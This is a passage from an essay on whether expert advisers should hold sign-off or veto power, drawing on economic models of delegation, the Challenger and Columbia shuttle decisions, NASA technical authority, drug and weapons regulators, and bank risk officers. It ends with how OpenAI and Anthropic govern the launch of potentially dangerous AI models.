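Churchill could have overruled Cherwell at any time, but he had few ways of checking what Cherwell told him about bombing. Economists have modelled relationships like this, in which one person has the right to decide and another has the knowledge. The models leave out nearly everything about a real headquarters, but economists can use them to calculate when the decision-maker should keep the expert as an adviser and when to let the expert decide.

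### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can reverse anything a subordinate proposes. But if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, the superior does better to approve the proposal than to risk choosing something worse. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and it gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

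Suppose a commander wants a new tactic. There are several candidates, and at least one is so bad that nobody would choose among them blindly. The commander finds out which are good with probability c, and his scientists do so with probability s. The tactic he likes best is worth B to him. The one the scientists like best is worth αB to him on average, where α is close to 1 if they want the same things. If the commander finds out for himself, he picks his favourite. If only the scientists find out, he accepts their proposal, and if nobody does, he keeps the old tactic. Before subtracting the effort of finding out, his expected gain is:

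B × [c + (1 − c)sα]

If the scientists have the right to decide, he gets his favourite only when he has found the answer and they have not:

B × [sα + (1 − s)c]

The difference is cs(1 − α)B, so formal authority matters only when both sides are informed and they disagree.

Suppose a commander nearly always follows his scientists' advice. In this invented example, he works out the answer himself one time in ten, they do so eight times in ten, and α is 0.9. He gets 74.8 per cent of B if he keeps the decision and 74 per cent if he hands it to them, so delegating would lose him very little.

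The commander would not gain much from handing over decisions either. Aghion and Tirole's main argument for doing so is that people investigate harder when nobody can overrule them. If the scientists' favourite tactic is worth V to them, the commander's favourite is worth βV to them, and he reaches his own view with probability c, then finding the answer is worth (1 − c)V to the scientists when he decides and (1 − cβ)V when they do. With c at 0.1 and β at 0.9, handing over the decision raises that value only from 0.90V to 0.91V. The incentive would be much stronger if the commander reached his own view more often and his aims were further from theirs. With c at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the value would rise from 0.4V to 0.7V. But Britain's wartime scientists found most of the important problems themselves, so they hardly lacked initiative.

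Fighter Command's Battle Orders of 1940 are probably an example of real authority, because few officers could judge what the scientist G. A. Roberts had drafted. The model also gives some support to Slessor, because a superior gains little from delegating a matter he already understands well, and Slessor knew much more about tired crews than about the theory of search.

Urgency also gives the expert more real authority. While a commander checks a proposed tactic, he loses the benefit of using it. Suppose the tactic will be useful for T days, and each day he has a chance h of finding something better. Without discounting, he should approve the tactic unchecked if α/(1 − α) is at least hT. If α is 0.9 and h is 10 per cent, checking is worthwhile only if the tactic will be useful for more than 90 days.

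Outsiders can't easily tell how much real authority an adviser has. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that subordinates may not propose what they expect their superiors to reject. If Harris seldom refused Dickins, he may have trusted the section, or, as Dyson believed, Dickins may have kept back whatever Harris would have refused.

### Why biased advice is vague

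An expert whose aims differ from the decision-maker's has a reason to slant his advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an expert who knows the truth exactly, wants a somewhat different decision, and can say anything without penalty. They showed that he will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.

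Suppose a commander has 100 aircraft and must decide how many to send on patrol over the Bay of Biscay. The best number for his command is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. His scientist knows the number but cares more about U-boats, and would always send 10 more. If the commander believed exact figures, the scientist would say 50 when the right number was 40. The commander would learn to subtract 10, the scientist would start adding 20, and before long the commander could learn nothing from the figures.

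A vaguer report can still be honest. Suppose the scientist says only "few", meaning fewer than 30, or "many", and the commander sends the middle of the reported range, 15 aircraft or 65. When the right number is exactly 30, the scientist would like 40, which is 25 away from both. He prefers 15 when the right number is lower and 65 when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie. "Few" is the more precise message because it goes against the scientist's preference for sending more aircraft.

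For the general case, measure the truth on a scale from 0 to 1 and let b be the difference in aims. Let the decider's loss be the square of his error, so that a mistake twice as large counts four times as much. The largest number of distinct messages, N, that the expert can credibly use is the largest whole number for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

and the decider's expected loss is then

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

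The loss would be 1/(12N²) if the N ranges were equally wide. The rest of the loss arises because each range is 4b wider than the one below it.

In the example, b is 0.1. Two messages are possible because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 is 0.4, which is below 1, but three would give 1.2. The expected loss with two messages is 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031. Its square root, about 0.18, gives a typical error of 18 aircraft. With no advice, the commander would always send 50, for a loss of 1/12 (about 0.083) and a typical error of 29 aircraft, so the vague advice is well worth having.

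If the scientist wanted 30 more aircraft instead of 10, b would be 0.3, and even two messages would be too many. Even if no patrols were needed, he would want 30 aircraft and would say "many" to get them. The commander should then ignore him and send 50.

### Handing over the decision

The alternative is to let the expert choose. Dessein (2000), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, studied when a superior should give up control to make better use of what people in the organisation know. In the patrol example, a scientist who decides for himself sends 10 aircraft too many every time. In general, his choice is wrong by b, and the commander's loss is b².

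| Difference in aims | Messages possible | Loss with advice | Loss if the expert decides | Typical error with advice | Error if the expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 13 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
| b = 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 18 aircraft | 10 aircraft |
| b = 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 25 aircraft | 20 aircraft |
| b = 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 29 aircraft | 30 aircraft |

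With b at 0.1, the commander's loss is three times as large if he keeps the decision as it is if he hands it to the scientist, because he loses more from vague advice than he would from the scientist's bias. With b at 0.3, he does slightly better to keep the decision, although the advice is worthless to him. In general, handing over the decision is better whenever the advice has any content. With two or more possible messages, the b²(N² − 1)/3 term in his loss from keeping the decision is at least b², which is his entire loss from handing it over. Advice loses all content once b reaches 0.25, but letting the scientist decide remains better than guessing until b is about 0.29.

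If Coastal Command's scientists wanted nearly what its commander wanted, this model implies that he should have let them decide, which would seem to be a strong argument against the wartime rule. But the model assumes that the commander has no knowledge of his own and cannot check what he hears. Officers could check the depth-charge study by counting the attack reports again, so Williams could be far more exact than the expert in the model. His estimate of U-boat density in the Bay fits the model better because officers could not check it in this way.

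Many military decisions were also a choice between yes and no. *Accept or Reject* models a decider who has no information of his own and must approve or refuse a project. In this model, advice leads to the same result as handing over the decision. Suppose a raid is equally likely to be worth anything from −100 to +100. The commander would fly any raid worth more than 0, but his more cautious scientist would approve only those worth at least 20. When the scientist says "fly", the raid is worth 60 on average, and when he says "don't", it is worth −40 on average. The commander therefore follows the advice in both cases, so the result is the same as if the scientist had decided.

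This holds only if the commander is unsure whether to fly. If raids were worth anything from −10 to +190, those the same scientist opposed would still be worth 5 on average, so the commander would ignore him. A veto would then change the outcome, as it might at a company convinced that almost every launch is worthwhile.

A commander could also let his scientists decide in practice while keeping the formal authority himself. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) extends Crawford and Sobel's situation to a long series of decisions, in which a superior who expects to stay has a reputation to protect. If her aims differ only slightly from the expert's, she often does best with "threshold delegation", letting the expert decide up to some limit. Aghion and Tirole similarly describe a superior who becomes known for stepping in only on important matters. But such an understanding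 depends on the superior who made it, and RAF commands changed hands during the war.

### Information in other people's hands

Britain's wartime scientists had to look for the truth, which the expert in Crawford and Sobel's model already knows. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changed the model so that the expert has to spend effort to learn. The expert then gathers only the information he is willing to share and shares all of it, so the decision-maker loses out on the questions the expert chose not to study. This may be part of the reason Bomber Command's operational research section said nothing about strategy.

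The wartime argument about access was that officers might hide their records from a scientist who had power over their plans. Aghion and Tirole consider a similar case in an extension of their model, where a subordinate can make his superior's investigation easier by telling her what he already knows. He gains from telling her only if the share of his best outcome that he would get from her choice (β) is greater than the chance that he finds a good project himself (e).

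In Aghion and Tirole's model, an officer can be treated as the subordinate and a scientist as a superior who can overrule him. If the officer finds a good plan seven times in ten, he will share his files with a scientist whose choices would give him 90 per cent of what he wants, but not with one whose choices would give him 40 per cent. If the officer keeps the decision, he never loses by sharing, because he can ignore the scientist. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this last result would survive in a richer model, but it is close to the wartime defence of keeping scientists as advisers.

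Officers can also fail to share information with a scientist who has no power. If sharing takes some effort, an officer who is nearly certain to find the answer himself will not bother. Montgomery, who observed his own battles, seems to have thought that sharing was not worth the effort.

The same paper also contains an opposing argument. If one of the possible projects would do harm, and the subordinate can prove which projects are safe, a superior who knows nothing can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful one. Sign-off could work like this, since an officer who needed a scientist's signature would have a reason to produce his trial results. It would not work for records that the scientist did not know existed, or for a danger that nobody could prove or rule out.

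Economists studying companies have reached both answers. *When Words Speak Louder Without Actions* (Levit, 2017) cites a model by Adams and Ferreira in which chief executives cooperate less with boards that intervene. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) argues that giving a company's chief information officer authority over computing can improve what the business units tell headquarters. Dividing control this way helps if the two sides' decisions work best together, but hurts if one can substitute for the other. By this reasoning, a scientist with power only over safety trials might still get honest records, because a command needs both a safe weapon and a good tactic for using it.

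### A veto in the expert's hands

A veto gives its holder less power than Dessein's superior hands over, because the holder can stop a tactic but cannot choose another. Dessein also considered a superior who lets the expert choose but keeps a veto. In the 2002 version of *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, he found that keeping the veto usually makes the superior worse off unless the two sides' aims are extremely far apart. A likely reason is that the expert starts proposing what will pass instead of what he thinks best.

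*Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes how general this is. A superior does better with a veto if poor projects are common enough and the veto stops the expert from going ahead with them. Mylovanov (2004) showed that a superior who can choose in advance what happens after a refusal can use a veto to achieve any result she could achieve under other rules, given what the expert knows and wants.

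In all of this work, the person who knows less holds the veto, as Harris already did over Dickins's proposals. A veto for scientists would give that power to the people who know more, an arrangement economists have studied less.

Levit describes a 1989 model by Matthews in which the informed side holds the veto and the threat of using it can only improve communication. But the veto holder in that model privately knows only her own preferences, which determine the proposals she would refuse. A scientist would know something the commander wants to know for its own sake, such as whether a depth charge will damage the aircraft that drops it.

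In Levit's own model, the informed side does have this sort of knowledge, but it can change a decision as well as stop it. He had boards and chief executives in mind, but the reasoning also applies to a scientist who could cut back a commander's plan but would lose something by doing so. The commander would ask for more than he wanted, expecting a cut. The scientist would exaggerate the danger to prevent this, and the commander would believe him less. Levit attributes this problem to the power to adjust a plan, so a power only to veto should largely avoid it.

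Levit also found that the less informed person may go ahead to find out whether the expert is bluffing, and this could happen with a veto. Suppose a cautious scientist gives ten warnings, three about grave dangers and seven about small ones that the commander would accept. The commander loses 100 points if he ignores a warning about a grave danger and 10 if he heeds a warning about a small one. If he cannot tell them apart and the scientist is only an adviser, he should heed them all, losing 70 points instead of 300. If the scientist has a veto but will use it only against grave dangers, the commander can ignore every warning and wait to see which operations the scientist stops.

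With these figures, the commander does better to ignore the scientist's warnings only if the scientist vetoes more than about 77 per cent of the grave cases. A commander who overestimated the scientist's willingness to veto would be worse off than if the scientist could only advise.

In an earlier version, *Governing Through Communication and Intervention*, Levit (2014) concluded that the power to intervene improves communication if the person overruled loses a lot from an intervention compared with the person intervening. For example, a commander who would have to explain every vetoed operation to the Air Staff has a good reason to listen before a veto. The published article, *Words Speak Louder without Actions* (Levit, 2020), adds that the power is especially likely to harm its holders when they lose little by intervening or when the two sides' aims are far apart.

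## What happened where safety experts were given sign-off?

Before each space shuttle flight, NASA collected written approvals from the people who had built and checked the shuttle. Contractors certified their own parts. Project managers at NASA's centres endorsed the certificates and passed them to the manager of the shuttle programme. About two weeks before launch, senior agency officials held a final review and declared the shuttle ready. No operation at a wartime RAF command depended on a scientist's signature, so NASA's record can show how people behave when an expert's refusal would stop something the expert's employer wants.

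### The night before Challenger

NASA planned to launch the shuttle Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. Pairs of rubber O-rings were meant to keep burning gas from escaping through the joints. On a flight a year earlier, the O-rings were at 53°F, the coldest so far, and gas blew past the first ring and left soot in the grease behind it. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F.

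Thiokol's engineers met on the afternoon before the launch, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center, asked them for a recommendation and insisted that engineers, not managers, make the decision. That evening they held a telephone conference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, the vice-president who signed the company's certificates, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

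George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but said he would not recommend launching over the company's objection. At that moment Thiokol had sign-off in practice, and could probably have stopped the launch by standing by its recommendation.

The engineers' evidence was incomplete. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, admitted he could not quantify the danger. When someone pointed out that gas had also blown past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more soot. Larry Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, cited tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device, not a real joint. He also objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, and said the limit might ground the shuttle until April.

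Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol's staff took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided among themselves. Kilminster rejoined the call, recommended a launch, and faxed a signed copy of the recommendation.

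The managers did have a technical argument. Mason testified that in earlier tests an O-ring had still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. But the commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The engineers understood the seals best, but the person with sign-off was a manager whose company depended on NASA's business.

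The managers had also changed what they were asking the engineers to prove. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that the boosters would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved this, because only one of the six joints failed. If each joint had a one in six chance of failing, an engineer who predicted the failure of any particular joint would probably be wrong, yet the chance that at least one would fail would be about two in three.

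### Who was not told

Stanley Reinartz ran Marshall's shuttle office. His deputy suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole shuttle programme, about Thiokol's objections, but Reinartz decided not to. Late that night Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about bad weather where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered them a matter for his own level, which he and Thiokol had resolved.

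Marshall's director, William Lucas, learned at five in the morning that some people at Thiokol had opposed the launch and that the company now supported it. He told nobody above him and testified that this was because he did not report to Aldrich. Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the NASA official in charge of space flight, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. So did the head of the Kennedy Space Center and the launch director, who said he would not have launched if he had known. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

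In July 1985, after a seal failed on an earlier flight, Marshall imposed a formal constraint on further launches until someone had dealt with the problem. Mulloy had the power to waive it and did so for six flights in a row without Moore or Aldrich knowing. His office also did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it sent up no anomaly reports. Neither the certificate Kilminster signed on 9 January nor the rest of the readiness paperwork, which was several inches thick, mentioned the O-rings.

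Sign-off therefore did little to make people disclose what they knew. A manager could sign without recording the doubts he had set aside, and his superiors could take his signature as evidence that there were none. Requiring the engineers' written reasons alongside the signature would have made those doubts harder to omit.

Boisjoly never asked for a veto, and testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then make its own decision. Blackett would have agreed, but the wartime rule also gave a section head direct access to his commander. Moore never heard Boisjoly's case. The right to telephone Moore, if someone had used it, might have saved Challenger just as surely as a veto.

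### An authority with no schedule to keep

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people. During launch, a 1.67-pound piece of foam had come off the external fuel tank and knocked a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the "silent safety" that investigators had described after Challenger. Instead it found overconfident managers who relied on cumbersome rules rather than the fundamentals of safety.

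The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority for the shuttle. Board member Stephen Turcotte told the journalist Graham Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". According to the recommendation, as published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set the technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

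Under this arrangement Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring constraint, and his office could not have decided that erosion was normal. But the authority would still have had to learn about the erosion from the people who examined the used boosters, and they worked for the programme and its contractors. The board therefore also wanted the authority to run the systems for reporting hazards.

NASA accepted much of this but left the final decision with its head, the Administrator. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, he delegates "technical authority" to the chief engineer, the chief of safety and the chief medical officer, who delegate it further down. The holders' pay does not come from the projects they oversee. Their rulings on their own requirements bind the project's managers, who can accept a ruling or ask for a higher-level review, according to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*. An unresolved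 dispute can go to the Administrator.

The head of the organisation can override this kind of sign-off. It still prevents a project manager from quietly waiving an expert's objection, because someone more senior has to take responsibility for the waiver.

NASA also gave individuals a formal way to object. *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (Leitner, 2023) describes a dissent as a substantive disagreement that the person considers important enough for more senior managers to review. A dissent too can go up to the Administrator. In an earlier set of training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, NASA admitted that in some notable cases dissenting views had never reached the right decision-makers.

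Under that earlier version, a dissenter had to ask explicitly for the disagreement to be recorded and resolved. That rule might not have helped on the night before Challenger's launch. When Thiokol came back on the line, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with its new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly was in the room in Utah but thought he had already done all he could.

### Two votes against Discovery

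The new arrangement faced a difficult case three years after Columbia, when NASA planned to launch the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121 on 1 July 2006. Foam wedges called ice-frost ramps covered the 37 metal fittings that held pressure lines and a cable tray in place on the shuttle's external tank. Some of this foam was certain to come off during launch. According to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006), the largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds, but computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away. A piece that size might destroy the shuttle if it came off at the worst time and place.

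Engineers had tested a new ramp in a wind tunnel, and it had failed. SpaceNews reported that in April the Administrator, Michael Griffin, broke an impasse among them by deciding to fly with the old ramps while work on a better design continued. NASA nevertheless classified the danger as "probable/catastrophic", which put it in the unacceptable-risk category. No shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category.

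At the readiness review in June, the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both registered "no-go". According to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006), a propulsion group from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable and warned that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program". Griffin decided to launch despite these objections.

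Neither Scolese nor O'Connor appealed. Both wrote by hand on the certificate that they opposed the flight but did not object to Griffin's decision. They accepted it mainly because they thought the foam threatened the shuttle and not its crew. If foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could try to repair it or wait on the International Space Station for another shuttle to fetch them. O'Connor added that the programme should not accept such a risk on its own, but that the Administrator could. He had voted no partly to make sure that the Administrator would make the decision.

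The two men also had nobody left in NASA to appeal to. A dissent would normally have led to a second review at a higher level, but Griffin had attended the first review and accepted the risk before they signed.

Griffin thought the "probable/catastrophic" rating was wrong. NASA also needed to finish building the space station with the shuttle, which the government intended to retire in 2010. He was willing to risk the programme but not the crew, and said he would not wish to continue the programme after another major accident.

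The distinction between shuttle and crew was weak because a rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps, which NASA had no time to change. O'Connor agreed that launching it would be a difficult decision. Serious damage to Discovery would also have been evidence that the engineers had underestimated the danger to the rescue flight. But the plan was more credible because Russian Soyuz capsules offered another way home.

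Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July.

Much more of the disagreement reached the person who decided than in 1986. Griffin heard the objections directly from the people who held them, and within days NASA (2006) published a statement in which both men said they wanted the ramps redesigned before the flight. Sign-off probably helped, because each man had to put his position in writing. But Griffin might have heard the same objections without any certificate to sign, because NASA had lost Columbia to foam only three years earlier and everyone involved knew that reporters and Congress were watching.

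Griffin's power to override the two men may also have made them more willing to vote no. O'Connor said he "was not going to lie down in the flame trench", the channel under the launch pad that carries away the exhaust. He could report that the risk exceeded the programme's limit and leave Griffin to decide whether to accept it. If his vote alone could have grounded the shuttle, he would have had to decide whether the danger justified that, and he might have voted yes.

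### Why one safe flight does not settle the argument

Discovery's safe landing does not show that Griffin was right, because the shuttle would probably have come home even if his critics were right about the risk. In June 2006, Harwood's *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks* described the "probable" rating as covering the roughly 17 flights left, but five days later Harwood described it as covering about 100. If "probable" means an even chance of losing a shuttle over the flights covered, the risk on each flight was about 4 per cent on the first reading and 0.7 per cent on the second, so Discovery would have had at least a 96 per cent chance of landing safely.

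If someone thought the risk per flight was equally likely to be 4 per cent or 0.1 per cent, one safe flight should raise their probability for the lower figure from 50 to 51 per cent. Even 17 safe flights with the same ramps would raise it only to about 66 per cent. NASA also planned to introduce a better ramp within several flights, so it would have learned less about the old one from later successes.

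Mulloy had relied on a similar record in 1986, when he pointed out that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing launch rules. If every flight had carried a 4 per cent risk of failure, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been 38 per cent. None of those flights had launched with O-rings colder than 53°F.

NASA could learn more from measuring the foam than from counting safe landings. Every launch tested 37 ramps, and engineers could compare the size and timing of any pieces that came off with their models' predictions. But no measurement could fully settle the dispute between Griffin and his two officials, because they disagreed about both the size of the risk and whether finishing the space station on time was worth it.

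### Real powers to stop, and a power to report

A range safety officer has a much stronger power than Scolese or O'Connor had. He works for the organisation that runs the launch site and can destroy a rocket in flight if it threatens people on the ground. When Challenger broke up, its two boosters flew on, and the officer on duty blew them up by radio command. Planners had already set limits on where the rocket could go, so he only had to see whether the boosters threatened to cross them. He did not have to weigh the value of the mission or win an argument with NASA. Many rockets now carry computers that apply such limits automatically.

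In the O-ring case, by contrast, nobody had agreed on a temperature limit for the joints before the argument began, and the evidence was open to interpretation. A veto works best when the danger is easy to measure and people can agree on the limit beforehand, as with the range officer's question.

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. In 1960, however, a drug could go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer assigned to the sedative thalidomide, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still holding it up when doctors in Europe discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required the agency's explicit approval and made companies prove that their drugs worked.

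This law put the burden of proof on those who wanted to go ahead, as Lund said Thiokol had done before that evening. It also gives companies a reason to disclose their trials, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, because a missing trial can delay or prevent approval. But patients can suffer while a good drug waits for approval, and this harm is much harder to see than the harm from a bad drug. Even the agency's reviewers can be overruled. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, approved the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen against their advice.

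Congress created the post of director of operational test and evaluation at the Pentagon in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The director approves the plans for testing major weapons in realistic conditions, then reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A major programme cannot move to full production until the director has reported, but it can go ahead even if the report is damning.

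| Official | Who holds the information | Who can override | Effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range safety officer | The officer, from the launch site's own tracking | In practice nobody, because he has only seconds to act | Launch teams must submit their flight plans in advance |
| Drug regulator | The company that ran the trials | Senior officials at the agency | Strong, because a company that withholds results risks losing approval |
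| Pentagon test director | The weapons programme and the services' testers | The Secretary can go ahead despite a bad report | Unwelcome findings reach Congress as well as the Secretary |

The test director can report straight to Congress, whereas Larnder's section had no direct route to the War Cabinet. An official with that kind of access would also have been useful to Boisjoly, whose objections got no further than Marshall. But the people the test director criticises can weaken his office without answering his reports. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office's staff cut by about half.

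### Risk managers in the banks

Accident investigations start from a disaster, so they seldom examine cases in which the same arrangement worked. Banks allow a broader comparison, because many entered the 2007–2008 financial crisis with very different arrangements for controlling risk. A chief risk officer oversees a bank's risks across all its businesses. Traders and lending departments hold much of the information this officer needs, and the chief executive and board can usually overrule the officer.

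Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. Together they held 78 per cent of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each company and year, the two economists built an index from six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive of the company
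- whether the officer was among its five best-paid people
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average

They combined these using principal component analysis, which in this case finds the weighted total that captures the most variation across all six.

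The main measure of danger was "tail risk", a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7 per cent. Banks with an index one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.6 per cent lower tail risk during it, as well as fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, an index one standard deviation higher went with tail risk that was 5.4 to 13.2 per cent lower the following year, depending on the method. For an average bank, that means a loss of about 4.1 to 4.4 per cent on its worst days instead of 4.7 per cent.

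Powerful risk officers may not have caused this reduction, because cautious banks may both take fewer risks and pay their risk officers well. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker controls in later years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. The result still held when they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in caution. But a bank that became more cautious might have cut its risks and promoted its risk officer at the same time.

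To deal with this, the economists predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000. A change in the bank's own attitude to risk could not have caused those reforms. The link with lower risk remained, so they concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not explain all of it. This still assumes that the other banks' reforms affected a bank's later losses only through its own controls, which is plausible but hard to prove.

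The risk officer's standing also does not explain all of the index's results. When the economists separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were linked mainly to better oversight, while higher profits were linked mainly to the officer's pay. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure alone had a significant link with tail risk.

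After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and Haubrich, compared changes in risk at banks that had to make these appointments with changes at other banks, and looked separately at banks close to the size thresholds. It found no evidence that either requirement changed how much risk banks took.

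The two results are compatible. Every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so having one no longer distinguished banks with strong controls from banks with weak ones. A bank that fills the post because the law requires it can still ignore the person who holds it. Lower risk may also be the wrong measure of a risk committee's value. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* that a committee can be valuable even if the bank takes as much risk as before.

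The six facts in the index do not include whether the risk officer could block a trade, or whether that power affected how much traders told the officer. The study is therefore evidence that senior, well-supported risk managers are associated with smaller losses, but not that a veto would reduce those losses further.

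## Who decides on a launch at AI companies now?

AI companies employ specialists to test new models for dangerous abilities, and they publish rules for how to act on the results. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, safety staff advise and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive decides together with a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer. The directors of both companies can intervene in some circumstances. Neither company needs a government's permission to launch a model in the United States or the European Union.

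### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles its most dangerous models. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest published. It addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers three ways a model might cause such harm: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself.

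OpenAI has defined two levels of danger in each area. A model is "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a deadly agent that does not yet exist.

Before OpenAI launches a new model, staff decide which scores on automated tests would suggest that it has reached one of these levels. They then run the tests on a version that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group can conclude whether the model has reached a level, or ask for deeper research, such as tests by outside experts.

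If the model is rated High, staff write a second report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose safer terms. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or his designate, who decides whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk.

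This is close to the wartime rule, but a member of the Safety Advisory Group may run a team that wants the launch to go ahead, whereas a wartime section head commanded no squadrons. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so the leadership can drop an awkward member by not reappointing them.

OpenAI has promised not to launch a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the chief executive has the last word on whether they do. In a hypothetical case, the group might find that users can get past a model's refusals once in every 50 attempts, and recommend offering it only to customers OpenAI has vetted. The chief executive could reply that the company's monitoring would catch anyone who misused the model, and launch it to everyone. He would have overruled his advisers without clearly breaking the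 framework.

The group has some powers of its own. It approves the company's accounts of how each kind of harm might happen, and it decides whether the framework applies to a model when this is unclear. It can also request more evidence, but OpenAI explicitly denied it the power to delay a decision by doing so. The leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster".

OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except where the details are too sensitive. Morton Thiokol's signed recommendation for the Challenger launch left out its engineers' doubts, and a record like OpenAI's would make such an omission harder. For major launches, the company also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, but it does not promise to publish the group's recommendation. Outsiders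 therefore cannot count how often the chief executive overrules his advisers, which Aghion and Tirole suggested as a measure of advisers' real authority.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The framework leaves this decision, like all final decisions, to the chief executive or his designate.

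### The board committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors, is above the chief executive. The company announced the committee in May 2024. That September, after a 90-day review of its safety processes, OpenAI said the committee would become an independent oversight body with authority to delay a launch over safety concerns, according to a Verge article by Peters. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The company's leaders were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases.

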